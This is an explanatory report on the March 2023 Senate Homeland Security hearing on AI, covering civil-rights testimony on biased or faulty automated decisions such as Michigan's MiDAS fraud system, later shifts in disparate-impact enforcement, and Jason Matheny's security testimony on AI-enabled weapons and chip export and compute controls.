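# Catastrophic risk and civil rights at the Senate hearing "Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities" (March 2023)

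## The hearing of 8 March 2023 and who was heard

On 8 March 2023, the United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing titled "Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities". Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, chaired it, and three witnesses testified over about ninety minutes. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs a digital-rights nonprofit, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, made the civil-rights case, arguing that Congress should first govern the automated systems that already affect who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, made the security case, arguing that AI was creating grave threats, including new cyber and biological weapons, and that the government was unprepared for them. Some of the threats he described posed catastrophic risk, meaning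 the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as an engineered pandemic.

Both cases involve a few technical terms. Machine learning, the dominant kind of AI, produces programs that learn from past data how to make predictions, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A large language model is a machine-learning system that learns from huge quantities of text and can then write text or computer code; OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. In the official transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Venkatasubramanian calls machine-learning systems "algorithms for making algorithms". They are hard to inspect partly because no person wrote the final procedure, so no one can simply say how it works.

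### The committee and its earlier AI laws

The panel took up both biased hiring software and biological weapons because the committee has a double remit. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Full Committee and Subcommittee Jurisdictions for the 119th Congress* reprints the text. Senate rules give the committee the duty of studying the "efficiency, economy, and effectiveness of all agencies and departments", along with the civil service and the organisation of the executive branch. A later resolution added most of the Department of Homeland Security. The older part of the remit therefore covers an agency that uses software to flag benefit fraud, and the newer part covers the department's defences against cyberattack.

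The same list does not include private employment, lending or consumer protection, and the only export policy it mentions is nuclear. So a bill on private companies' hiring tools, or on the sale of AI chips, would ordinarily go to other committees. The committee can investigate more widely than it can legislate, since its inquiries may extend to any person or corporation.

Congress had already passed three laws on the government's own use of AI, and all three had gone through this committee:

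- The AI in Government Act of 2020 created a centre of AI expertise in the General Services Administration, an agency that handles federal property and purchasing, and required the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to give agencies guidance on using AI.
- The AI Training Act of October 2022 requires OMB to provide yearly AI training for the federal employees who buy and manage technology.
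- The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and, where practicable, publish them, and requires the Department of Homeland Security to write policies on buying and using AI.

Republicans contributed to this work. The first page of the U.S. Congress' *S. 1363* (2019), the Senate version of the AI in Government Act, lists Peters as a co-sponsor and shows that Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, reported it from the committee in June 2020.

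The details of the two 2022 laws lean towards civil rights. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022) requires the course to cover the risks of AI, "including discrimination and risks to privacy", though also trends in homeland and national security. The Advancing American AI Act, in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, gave OMB a year to find a way of making AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and of securing the systems against misuse. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days for its policies, a deadline still more than three months away on the day of the hearing.

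Both laws also exclude much of the security establishment. The training law does not cover the Defense Department or the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. The Advancing American AI Act exempts the Defense Department from its inventory requirement and the intelligence agencies from all of its provisions. So by March 2023 the committee had begun to legislate on the matters that Givens and Venkatasubramanian raised, at least inside government, but had done very little about the threats that Matheny described.

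### New technology and voluntary rules

ChatGPT had been public for a little over three months at the time of the hearing. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, six days later, so the witnesses could not take it into account when they discussed language models.

One federal rule on AI hardware was already binding. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The government's two best-known documents on building and using AI responsibly, however, were voluntary.

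The first was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published on 4 October 2022 after more than a year of consultation. It sets out five principles:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before they put it to use, and keep monitoring it afterwards.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Automated systems should not treat people of a protected group worse, or produce worse outcomes for them, without justification.
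- **Data privacy.** People should have protection against abusive uses of their data, and a say in how others use it.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human being who can put an error right.

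This is rights-based governance, in which the rules start from what the operator of a system owes to the person it affects and apply however simple or advanced the technology is. Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint, defended including simple technology in an interview for Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022). He said that a spreadsheet whose score keeps someone in jail before trial is as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same. He also compared the Blueprint's approach to the testing of medicines. That comparison overstates the Blueprint's power, because the Food and Drug Administration can keep an untested drug off the market, while the Blueprint gave no official the power to stop anything.

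The second document was the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, released it in January 2023. Givens listed for the senators the qualities that the Framework uses to define a trustworthy system. Such a system works accurately and dependably, is safe and secure, and can withstand disruption. Someone is accountable for it, and people can find out how it works and understand its results. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check. The Framework overlaps heavily with the Blueprint but considers the system from the perspective of the organisation responsible for it. "Secure" here refers to qualities of the system itself, such as resistance to attack. A language model could be secure in this sense and still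 help someone write malicious code, which was closer to Matheny's concern.

### The three witnesses

Each witness had spent years working on the problem they raised with the committee. Givens was president of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (Givens, 2023) describes CDT as a nonpartisan nonprofit working for civil rights, civil liberties and democratic values in the digital age. Givens had previously been chief counsel for intellectual property and antitrust on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and then the founding executive director of a technology law institute at Georgetown University.

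Venkatasubramanian, a professor at Brown University, had turned to algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people justly, after earlier work in fields such as data mining and computational geometry. He had recently finished fifteen months as an adviser in the White House science office. Venkatasubramanian (2023) told the committee in *Hearing on AI* that his work there included developing the Blueprint. The safeguards he asked Congress to write into law closely followed its five principles, so he was partly recommending his own work.

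Matheny had led White House policy on technology and national security, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, and served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. RAND ran three research centres for the Defense Department and one for the Department of Homeland Security.

Matheny, who made the security case, and Venkatasubramanian, who made the civil-rights case, had both served in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The two cases therefore did not divide neatly into the government's view and that of outside critics.

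### Peters's opening statement

Peters named both kinds of risk and did not rank them. Peters (2023), in *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, began with the benefits, from new drugs to self-driving vehicles, and then said that often even the engineers who design a model do not fully understand how it reaches its results. He next discussed discrimination by race, sex, age or disability in areas such as criminal justice, college admissions and home loans, and pointed out that the people harmed may not know that AI played any part.

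He turned to adversaries only after that. He spoke of false information from ChatGPT and of deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings of real people. He warned that if China led in AI, Americans might have to buy tools from a rival that did not share their values. He closed with the future of work and the laws on federal AI that he had passed in the previous Congress.

The security risks he described were milder than Matheny's. The worst case in his statement is false information that causes "widespread panic and fear", and the statement does not mention cyber or biological weapons. Matheny introduced catastrophic risk to the hearing in his testimony.

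### The dispute over Jordan Peterson

Before anyone testified, the two senior senators in the room argued about a fourth witness. Johnson was sitting in for Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's ranking member (the leader of its minority members), who was at another hearing. Johnson had wanted to call Jordan Peterson, a Canadian psychologist and author well known for conservative views on culture and politics.

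Johnson said that Paul had asked him to stand in only the previous Thursday. He had moved quickly, and Peterson had worked on his testimony and agreed to appear by video, for which the technology was available. Johnson said that in his six years as chairman he had rarely received testimony much more than a day ahead and had never vetted the minority's witnesses. He called the reasons he had heard over the weekend, including one about a book, a "pretext", and said he suspected an ideological motive.

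Peters replied that planning had begun a month earlier and that his staff had repeatedly asked Paul's side for a witness. His staff set a deadline of Thursday and heard nothing. Paul's side proposed Peterson at 8 p.m. on Friday, two business days before the hearing, and asked for testimony by video. Peters said that every witness had appeared in person for well over a year and that staff of both parties interviewed each one beforehand. He said Peterson was welcome to testify on those terms and could also be the minority's witness at a later AI hearing.

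Peterson gave a third account on social media, according to *Dems Block Jordan Peterson From Testifying At Senate Hearing* in The Daily Wire, where he was a host. He wrote that the explanation about remote testimony was false and that a Democratic staff member had accused him of "promoting child abuse".

Johnson and Peters agreed that the name came late and that the request was for video. Those facts are enough to explain a refusal under the rules Peters described. They do not rule out a second motive, and Peters never answered the remark about the book in the exchange. Johnson said he would take up the offer of a later hearing, but he called the chairman's action something "we will not condone, which is why no Republicans will attend this hearing". The Washington Times (2023) reported that he then walked out.

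### The written statements

Peterson's testimony went into the record, and Johnson read parts of it aloud in place of an opening statement. It began with the power of the new language models. ChatGPT had scored 1020 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which Peterson equated with an IQ of about 110. This is weak evidence, because such conversions are based on human test-takers, and a program can do well on an exam while failing at tasks any student can do. Peterson mainly feared state power. He foresaw a Western version of China's "social credit" system, in which a government would use cameras, digital records and AI to track people and cut off their money. He wanted to ban surveillance cameras and make false digital representations of living people a serious crime.

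One of Peterson's proposals comes close to the civil-rights case. He wrote that machines should never have the authority to "ticket, try, punish" or to limit what people may do economically. This is stricter than the Blueprint, which accepts automated decisions if people can reach a human to correct them. But Peterson was concerned about control of the whole population, and the passages Johnson read did not mention discrimination between groups.

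Two more statements went into the record, one from Data and Society, a nonprofit institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology, and one from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In the R Street statement, *Statement for the Record on “Artificial Intelligence”*, Thierer (2023) made the argument against new regulation that no witness made in person. He credited America's lead in digital technology to "freedom to innovate by default" and blamed European data rules for leaving Europe with few large technology firms. He wanted the government to use existing laws before adding new ones, and to judge systems by their results. He argued that requiring perfect transparency before anything could launch would create paperwork that stifled innovation.

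Thierer still praised the NIST Framework, as Givens did, but their agreement was limited. He liked it because it was flexible and had been negotiated among many interested parties. Givens saw it as a starting point and also wanted legislation requiring companies to analyse and document their high-risk systems.

### Who asked the questions

The committee's transcript lists Johnson and Rick Scott of Florida among the senators present, and MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, wrote that few Republicans attended. But no Republican questioned a witness. The questions came from Peters, Richard Blumenthal, Maggie Hassan, Alex Padilla, Kyrsten Sinema and Jacky Rosen, all Democrats except Sinema, an independent.

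The hearing is limited evidence of opinion in the Senate. Only six of the committee's fifteen members asked questions, none of them among its seven Republicans, and the panel had no minority witness. The questions are fair evidence of what interested the Democratic side of one committee in early 2023, but not of whether Republicans found the civil-rights case or the security case more persuasive, or rejected both.

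Later hearings give some idea of what was missing. In May 2023 Paul was back for another of the committee's AI hearings, where WUKY's *Sen. Paul issues dire warning about government use of artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that he cited George Orwell and accused the government of using AI to "surveil and censor" protected speech. His complaint, like Peterson's, was about what the state might do with AI. Johnson took part in another hearing that November. Tech Policy Press' *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* reported that he called the issue incredibly important and doubted that "this dysfunctional place" would come up with the right answers.

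## The civil-rights case about automated decisions

Givens and Venkatasubramanian testified separately, but their evidence and proposals overlap so much that they amount to a single argument:

1. Automated systems already help to decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or a public benefit, and who stays in jail before trial.
2. These systems make errors and repeat the bias in their data, and they can do so to thousands of people at once.
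3. The people affected often do not know that a program assessed them, so they cannot contest the result.
4. Laws against discrimination and deception already apply, but regulators cannot enforce them without knowing where such systems are in use and how well they perform.
5. Congress should therefore require disclosure and testing, from businesses as well as government agencies.

In his written statement, Venkatasubramanian listed dozens of uses of automated decisions, including parole, tenant screening and insurance pricing, to show how widespread they had become. The list shows that these uses exist but not how common they are. Givens came closest to giving a figure, citing a 2022 survey in which nearly one in four organisations reported using automation or AI in human-resources work. That could mean anything from arranging interviews to rejecting applicants, so the survey does not measure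 how many hiring decisions software was making.

### How automated decisions go wrong

Venkatasubramanian's phrase "algorithms for making algorithms" describes a process with two stages. In hiring, a developer gives a learning algorithm thousands of old applications, each marked with what happened to the applicant. The learning algorithm finds patterns that separate the successes from the failures and uses them to produce a new algorithm that scores future applicants. To illustrate the danger of a rule that nobody wrote, Venkatasubramanian told Peters that doctors who do not know how a program reads a tissue scan cannot tell when it has missed a cancer or reported one that is not there.

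The scoring rule also picks up the bias in the old decisions, which Venkatasubramanian summed up as "bias in, bias out". If a company has mostly hired men, the patterns that predict success will include signs of being a man. Deleting applicants' sex from their files does little good when other details reveal it, such as a degree from Smith College, a women's college. When Peters asked whether larger datasets would help, Venkatasubramanian replied that more data with the same bias would make things worse. He recommended checking the data, the training and the results in use, which he thought would remove much of the bias but perhaps not all of it.

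His written statement covers several other kinds of failure. Cameras in one company's delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses. A health-care system produced racially biased results. It relied on past treatment costs, which understate the needs of people who received less care. Disabled law students worried that exam-monitoring software would treat their screen readers and longer breaks as signs of cheating. In policing, errors can reinforce themselves when departments use predictions to send officers to a neighbourhood, the officers make arrests there, and the arrests then seem to confirm the predictions.

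Givens was particularly concerned about scale. A prejudiced recruiter harms the applicants they review, but a biased program that many employers buy can shut the same people out of an entire industry. She also pointed out that one company usually designs the tool and others use it, which makes it unclear who should keep testing it.

### Measuring disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, recognises two kinds of case, which the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins distinguishes by intent. In disparate treatment, an employer deliberately treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic. In disparate impact, a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, which can be unlawful even if nobody intended harm. Disparate impact usually fits software better, because a developer can build a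 biased system without intending to.

The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) contain a rough test called the four-fifths rule, which compares a group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and software picks 60 of the men and 18 of the women for interview. The men's rate is 60/200, or 30%, and the women's is 18/100, or 18%. The ratio is 0.18/0.30 = 0.6. The software would have had to pick 24 women to reach 0.8.

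A low ratio alone does not prove discrimination. If ten men and ten women had applied, and five men and three women got interviews, the ratio would also be 0.6, but one more interview for a woman would have raised it to 0.8. Even when the numbers are large, the employer can defend the software by showing that it measures something the job requires. The applicant can then answer that another method would work as well and exclude fewer women. These arguments require the totals for each group, but a woman whom the software rejects knows only her own result, which is why the two witnesses emphasized disclosure.

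### The hiring examples

Amazon developed the best-known of the faulty hiring tools. According to Givens, the company discovered that a résumé screener it was building scored résumés lower if they mentioned women's colleges or women's sports teams, and it scrapped the project. Venkatasubramanian, who did not name the company, told the senators that the system had started "rejecting" such candidates, which makes it sound more like a finished product. The example is good evidence of how bias gets into a system, but weaker evidence that women lost jobs. It also shows a company finding the fault itself.

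In Givens's strangest example, a reporter tested an English-language automated interview by answering in German. The software still rated her a 73% match for the job. A psychologist working with the company explained that the algorithm had inferred personality traits from her voice. One test cannot show how often this happens, but the software may have failed to measure suitability for the job without being unfair to any group. The four-fifths rule could miss this failure, because a program that scores people at random will select every group at about the same rate. A test for bias is therefore not enough without a test of whether the system works. Venkatasubramanian called most claims that software can read emotions from faces or from the way people walk "completely bogus".

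### Michigan's fraud system

The largest failure described in the testimony happened in Michigan, the state Peters represents. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud in benefit claims and impose penalties. Givens wrote that it wrongly classified applications from between 20,000 and 40,000 people as fraudulent. Some of these people had their wages or bank accounts seized and went bankrupt.

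The state's own figures broadly support her. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

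That comes to about 44,000 reversed cases, or 70%, the same totals as in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). One person could have several cases. The agency said 49,910 people were accused of fraud in the period but did not say how many of them it had wrongly accused. If the reversals were spread evenly, roughly 35,000 people would have been wrongly accused, which is within Givens's range.

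Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports a higher error rate of 93%. The Associated Press (2017) reported that this rate covered about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, so it applies to the first batch of cases, not the whole programme.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The state was wrong to call them frauds, though many of them did owe money. In other cases, the agency had handled wages incorrectly. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017), partway through reviewing the cases that staff had helped to decide, reported that averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of the reversals. If someone earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter, averaging spreads the $6,000 over all thirteen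 weeks. The person then appears to have earned about $460 a week while claiming benefits, so an honest claim looks false.

The lack of human review was a failing, and Bridge Michigan reported that the state later acknowledged it. But there is little reason to think that a human check would have been enough, because the state reversed 44% of the findings in the 22,589 cases that investigators had looked at. An official who starts from a computer's accusation may just agree with it. The cases that went to investigators may have differed from the rest, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure exactly what the investigators added.

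The state announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), the claimants alleged that the agency had seized their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. Givens told the senators that Michigan had "recently paid" millions to victims, but the state had not yet paid the settlement. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) dates final approval to 29 January 2024, with payments to follow by the end of March. Bridge Michigan reported that about 3,200 people joined the class action, so the settlement averages about $6,250 each before lawyers' fees. Separately, the state had begun refunding $20.8 million in 2017.

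### Home care, and whether simple automation counts

Givens's other main evidence about government came from court rulings in Idaho, Arkansas, Oregon and West Virginia. Those states had used algorithms to help decide how much home care disabled people could receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and some people lost care they needed to live independently. Her organisation's study of the rulings found that the programmes had violated due process because the tools contained design errors, could not be explained and left people without human review. Venkatasubramanian added that the errors in Idaho's system came to light only after someone demanded an explanation of it. The rulings are stronger evidence than the hiring anecdotes because the states had a chance to defend themselves in court. They are less relevant to hiring or lending because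 the constitutional right to due process restrains governments, not private companies.

Much of the government evidence also has little to do with AI in the modern sense. Averaging someone's wages over a quarter is simple arithmetic. This weakens part of the argument, because people wrote the rule that caused MiDAS's wage error, and an audit for biased training data would not have found it. The agency might have found it with an ordinary trial, by running the software on a few hundred cases that experienced staff had already decided and comparing the answers.

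Venkatasubramanian's proposals, like the Blueprint, also apply to simple technology, so they cover that kind of trial. MiDAS is therefore strong evidence for testing, notice and appeals, but much weaker evidence about how well a modern AI system would do the same job.

### What the witnesses wanted Congress to do

Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to write safeguards like the Blueprint's into law, for private companies as well as government. He wanted independent testing before and after a system went into use, and someone clearly responsible for overseeing each system. He also wanted operators to state the likely harms and how they would reduce them, people to have a human alternative "wherever reasonable", and operators to be required to report on all of these safeguards.

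When Peters asked who should hold agencies to such rules, Venkatasubramanian chose OMB and the National AI Initiative Office, which Congress had created to coordinate federal work on AI. For private companies, he preferred the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. He also said that an agency buying a system should consult the people the system would affect, limit the contract to a specific task, demand test results for that task before buying, and keep control of people's data.

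Givens relied more on existing law. She wanted agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, to write guidance for the industries they know and to bring cases. A vendor that exaggerates what its software can do may be guilty of a deceptive practice, and a tool with a disparate impact may break civil-rights law. For new legislation, she pointed to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make companies test their high-risk systems and share the analysis with a regulator, but she called such bills "not a solve-all". She also reported that advocates working on public benefits wanted people to have a quick appeal to a human before a state could take their wages.

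Both witnesses praised the rights-based Blueprint and the risk-based NIST Framework. The difference between the two approaches matters when errors are rare. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000. Under a risk-based approach, the bank weighs the likelihood and severity of that error against the cost of reducing it, and may decide to accept it. Under a rights-based approach, the bank still owes the rejected applicant an explanation and someone to appeal to. The approaches are compatible if risk determines how much testing a system needs and rights guarantee everyone a minimum level of protection. They conflict when a company decides that an appeals process costs more than the errors do. Neither witness told the senators what should happen then, though Venkatasubramanian's phrase "wherever reasonable" leaves some room to consider cost.

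### The objection to new rules

The main objection on the record to these proposals is the R Street statement, in which Thierer preferred using existing laws and judging systems by their results. His warning about demanding perfect transparency applies to one of the proposals. Venkatasubramanian wanted it to be "very clear" why a system made each individual decision, but he had just told the senators that nobody knows for sure why machine-learning systems produce the results they do. Taken literally, his rule would keep many of these systems out of use. He might accept that for decisions about bail or benefits, but he did not say so.

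The best reply to Thierer is that no one can judge outcomes unless someone records them. In the hiring example, a regulator or a court can calculate the ratio of 0.6 only if the employer counts applicants by sex and discloses the totals. Thierer's own approach therefore requires some record-keeping and disclosure. Waiting for harm before acting can also leave people without compensation for years. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud rulings in 2015, but the class action's members were still waiting for their money in January 2024.

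This reply is a better argument for test results and records than for long written assessments, which a company can complete without improving anything. Givens's footnotes include an example in which her organisation examined a hiring vendor's "explainability statement" and concluded that it mostly failed to explain what the product did.

Relying on existing law was a reasonable position in March 2023, and Givens partly shared it. But it depends on the government enforcing that law.

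### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. The order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). That September the EEOC announced that it would end its disparate-impact investigations, according to a letter to its chair from Representative Bobby Scott, a Virginia Democrat. The commission's strategic plan still lists hiring technology as a priority, but Seyfarth Shaw notes that the order makes it hard to pursue cases over technology that discriminates unintentionally.

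The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026. Its Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC had interpreted them. The department said the EEOC's guidelines made employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race. Under the department's approach, tests and other selection methods would be presumed job-related. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, only "irrational or arbitrary practices" with no plausible connection to the job could create liability. In the hiring example, the employer would no longer have to prove that its software measured anything useful. Instead, the rejected women would have to show that the software had no plausible connection to the job, which is hard when they cannot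 inspect it.

Former EEOC leaders disputed the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, they argued that the Supreme Court has treated the provisions as enforceable for years, and that the department relied on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts.

In August 2026 the FTC, which Venkatasubramanian had favored for policing private companies, also pared back its use of disparate impact (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). The commission argued that it has no authority to allege unintentional discrimination, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. This position does not necessarily affect cases against vendors that make false claims about their products.

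The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule for measuring disparate impact. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workforce. Those reports do not count rejected applicants, so they could not show by themselves that a hiring tool is biased, but they help investigators decide where to look. Federal policy has moved away from the disclosure that both witnesses wanted.

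### Private lawsuits and state laws

An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, and private citizens can still sue. Derek Mobley sued about two weeks before the hearing, alleging that screening software from Workday, which many employers use, had discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of those employers, and in May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The first is directly relevant to Givens's worry about who is responsible when one company designs a tool and another uses it.

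Congress had not passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act by the end of 2024, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Colorado's May 2024 law came closer to what the witnesses wanted. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Users also had to carry out impact assessments, notify people and offer an appeal. The legislature postponed the law in August 2025, before these duties took effect.

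Such state laws also face federal opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and singled out Colorado's for criticism. The order could not itself overturn a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

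Employers can now also use language models to screen résumés, and early audits have produced conflicting results about bias. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington found that three models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and women's names in 11%. In 2025 the researcher David Rozado tested 22 models and found that they tended to prefer candidates with women's names. The studies used different models and methods, so an employer would have to test the product it buys on its own applicants rather than assume that either result applies.

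## The security case and the control of AI chips

Matheny focused mainly on what AI might soon let people do, whereas Givens and Venkatasubramanian argued from decisions that software had already made about people. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) warned of "grave security challenges for which we are currently unprepared". He named new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation, and the design of advanced biological weapons.

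He gave four reasons why security agencies would struggle with AI. Private companies drive the technology, often outside the government's security rules. It advances faster than agencies can change their policies. The experts who can assess it mostly work in the private sector and have rarely worked on national security. AI also gives intelligence agencies little to look for. A missile factory may show up in satellite photographs, but a data centre that trains a medical model looks much like one that trains a model to attack power grids.

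He said rivalry with China and Russia made these problems worse because both were pursuing military AI. The United States led the field, but China's national strategy aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Matheny was fairly optimistic when Kyrsten Sinema asked about that contest. China and the United States each accounted for about 25% of the world's research spending. Counting allies raised the American share to about 65% but left China's unchanged.

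Matheny spoke of national security, not catastrophe or extinction. National security is broader than either, since the theft of a chip design can damage it without hurting anyone. Extinction risk is narrower than catastrophic risk because it covers only the death of everyone. An engineered pathogen clearly belongs under catastrophic risk, an attack on a power grid might, and most disinformation does not. The committee's members soon adopted the term "catastrophic risk". An opening statement at a subcommittee hearing in September 2023, in a transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, applies "catastrophic risks" to AI that helps terrorists use unconventional weapons.

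### How AI could help attackers

According to the transcript from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Matheny told Maggie Hassan that language models' ability to write computer code was getting less attention than their poems and stories but could matter more for security. He said that only states could run the most capable hacking programmes at the time, but that many more people could do so with much less skill if models could write attack software in quantity. The same tools would also help defenders, and he did not know which side would gain more.

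His example in biology was AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It showed that AI could speed up other sciences, and he feared the same speedup would help someone design pathogens more dangerous than natural ones. He was thinking mostly of governments. He said China had invested in biological weapons and shown interest in ones that target ethnic groups, but he cited no source for this.

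The two arguments therefore concern different attackers. The cyber argument is about how many people could mount a serious attack, while the biological one, as he gave it, is about what a well-funded state could achieve. Most later experiments on biological misuse have tested a third possibility, that a chatbot helps a small group without state backing.

### Eight recommendations

Matheny suggested eight things that the Department of Homeland Security and other security agencies could do:

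1. Keep cyber strategies, and the teams that test defences by playing the attacker, up to date with AI.
2. Work with NIST, industry and allies on international standards that put privacy, security and safety first.
3. Consider a regulatory framework that weighs AI's effects on national security, civil liberties and competitiveness.
4. Treat high-performance AI hardware as critical infrastructure, and consider requirements for tracking where it goes and what people use it for.
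5. Gather more intelligence on AI developers in adversary states, and share information with researchers and industry.
6. Bring private experts into government through short or part-time appointments.
7. Require safety and security measures in the AI that the government buys, and techniques such as watermarking, which lets software recognise AI-generated text and images.
8. Spend more on biosecurity and biodefence.

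Much of the security case was compatible with the civil-rights case. Matheny named civil liberties in his third recommendation, and both he and Venkatasubramanian wanted to use the government's buying power. No other witness made a proposal like Matheny's on hardware, and he put it cautiously, asking the government only to "consider" tracking.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. Compute controls are rules on who may obtain or use large amounts of it. They appeal to governments because chips are physical objects, which officials can count and thieves cannot copy as they could a trained model. They also appeal because very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML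 is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits.

Governments can apply controls at several points:

| Control | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | A seller needs permission to ship chips to certain countries or buyers | Buyers can smuggle or resell chips afterwards |
| Location tracking | The owner, or the chip itself, shows where the chip is after the sale | A location does not reveal what the chip is computing |
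| Reporting threshold | A company tells the government about very large training runs or groups of chips | Smaller projects escape notice |
| Cloud rule | A company that rents out computing power checks its customers, or needs a licence to serve some of them | Customers can hide behind front companies |

A trusted server can check a chip's location without a satellite receiver by sending the chip a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message gets there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in the right place, this can show that the chip is not in China, but not which building it is in.

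On 19 April 2023 Matheny gave a Senate Armed Services subcommittee much more specific proposals. He said the government should keep strong export controls on leading AI chips, while licensing harmless uses of chips that it could slow down remotely. He wanted companies to report any group of more than 1,000 AI chips, and Defense Department contracts to require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities before training large models. He also proposed research into controls built into chips to stop anyone developing large models without safeguards. On the connection to weapons, he said the most likely danger came from models stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

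In June, Matheny repeated most of this to the House science committee in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and proposed that companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. His April figure was 10^27 "bit operations", a different unit. If each 16-bit operation counts as 16 bit operations, that is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, close to the June figure.

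### How many chips reach the threshold

President Biden adopted the same number in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Suppose a company wants to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days using Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each achieves 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), so the company needs roughly 32,000 chips. With twice the speed, from a newer chip or 8-bit arithmetic, it would need about 16,000.

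Matheny's limit of 1,000 chips was far stricter, since 1,000 chips running at the same speed would take almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations. The order also required reports on large groups of chips, but only those with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. It therefore covered a handful of the richest companies, while Matheny's proposal would also have covered many universities and smaller firms.

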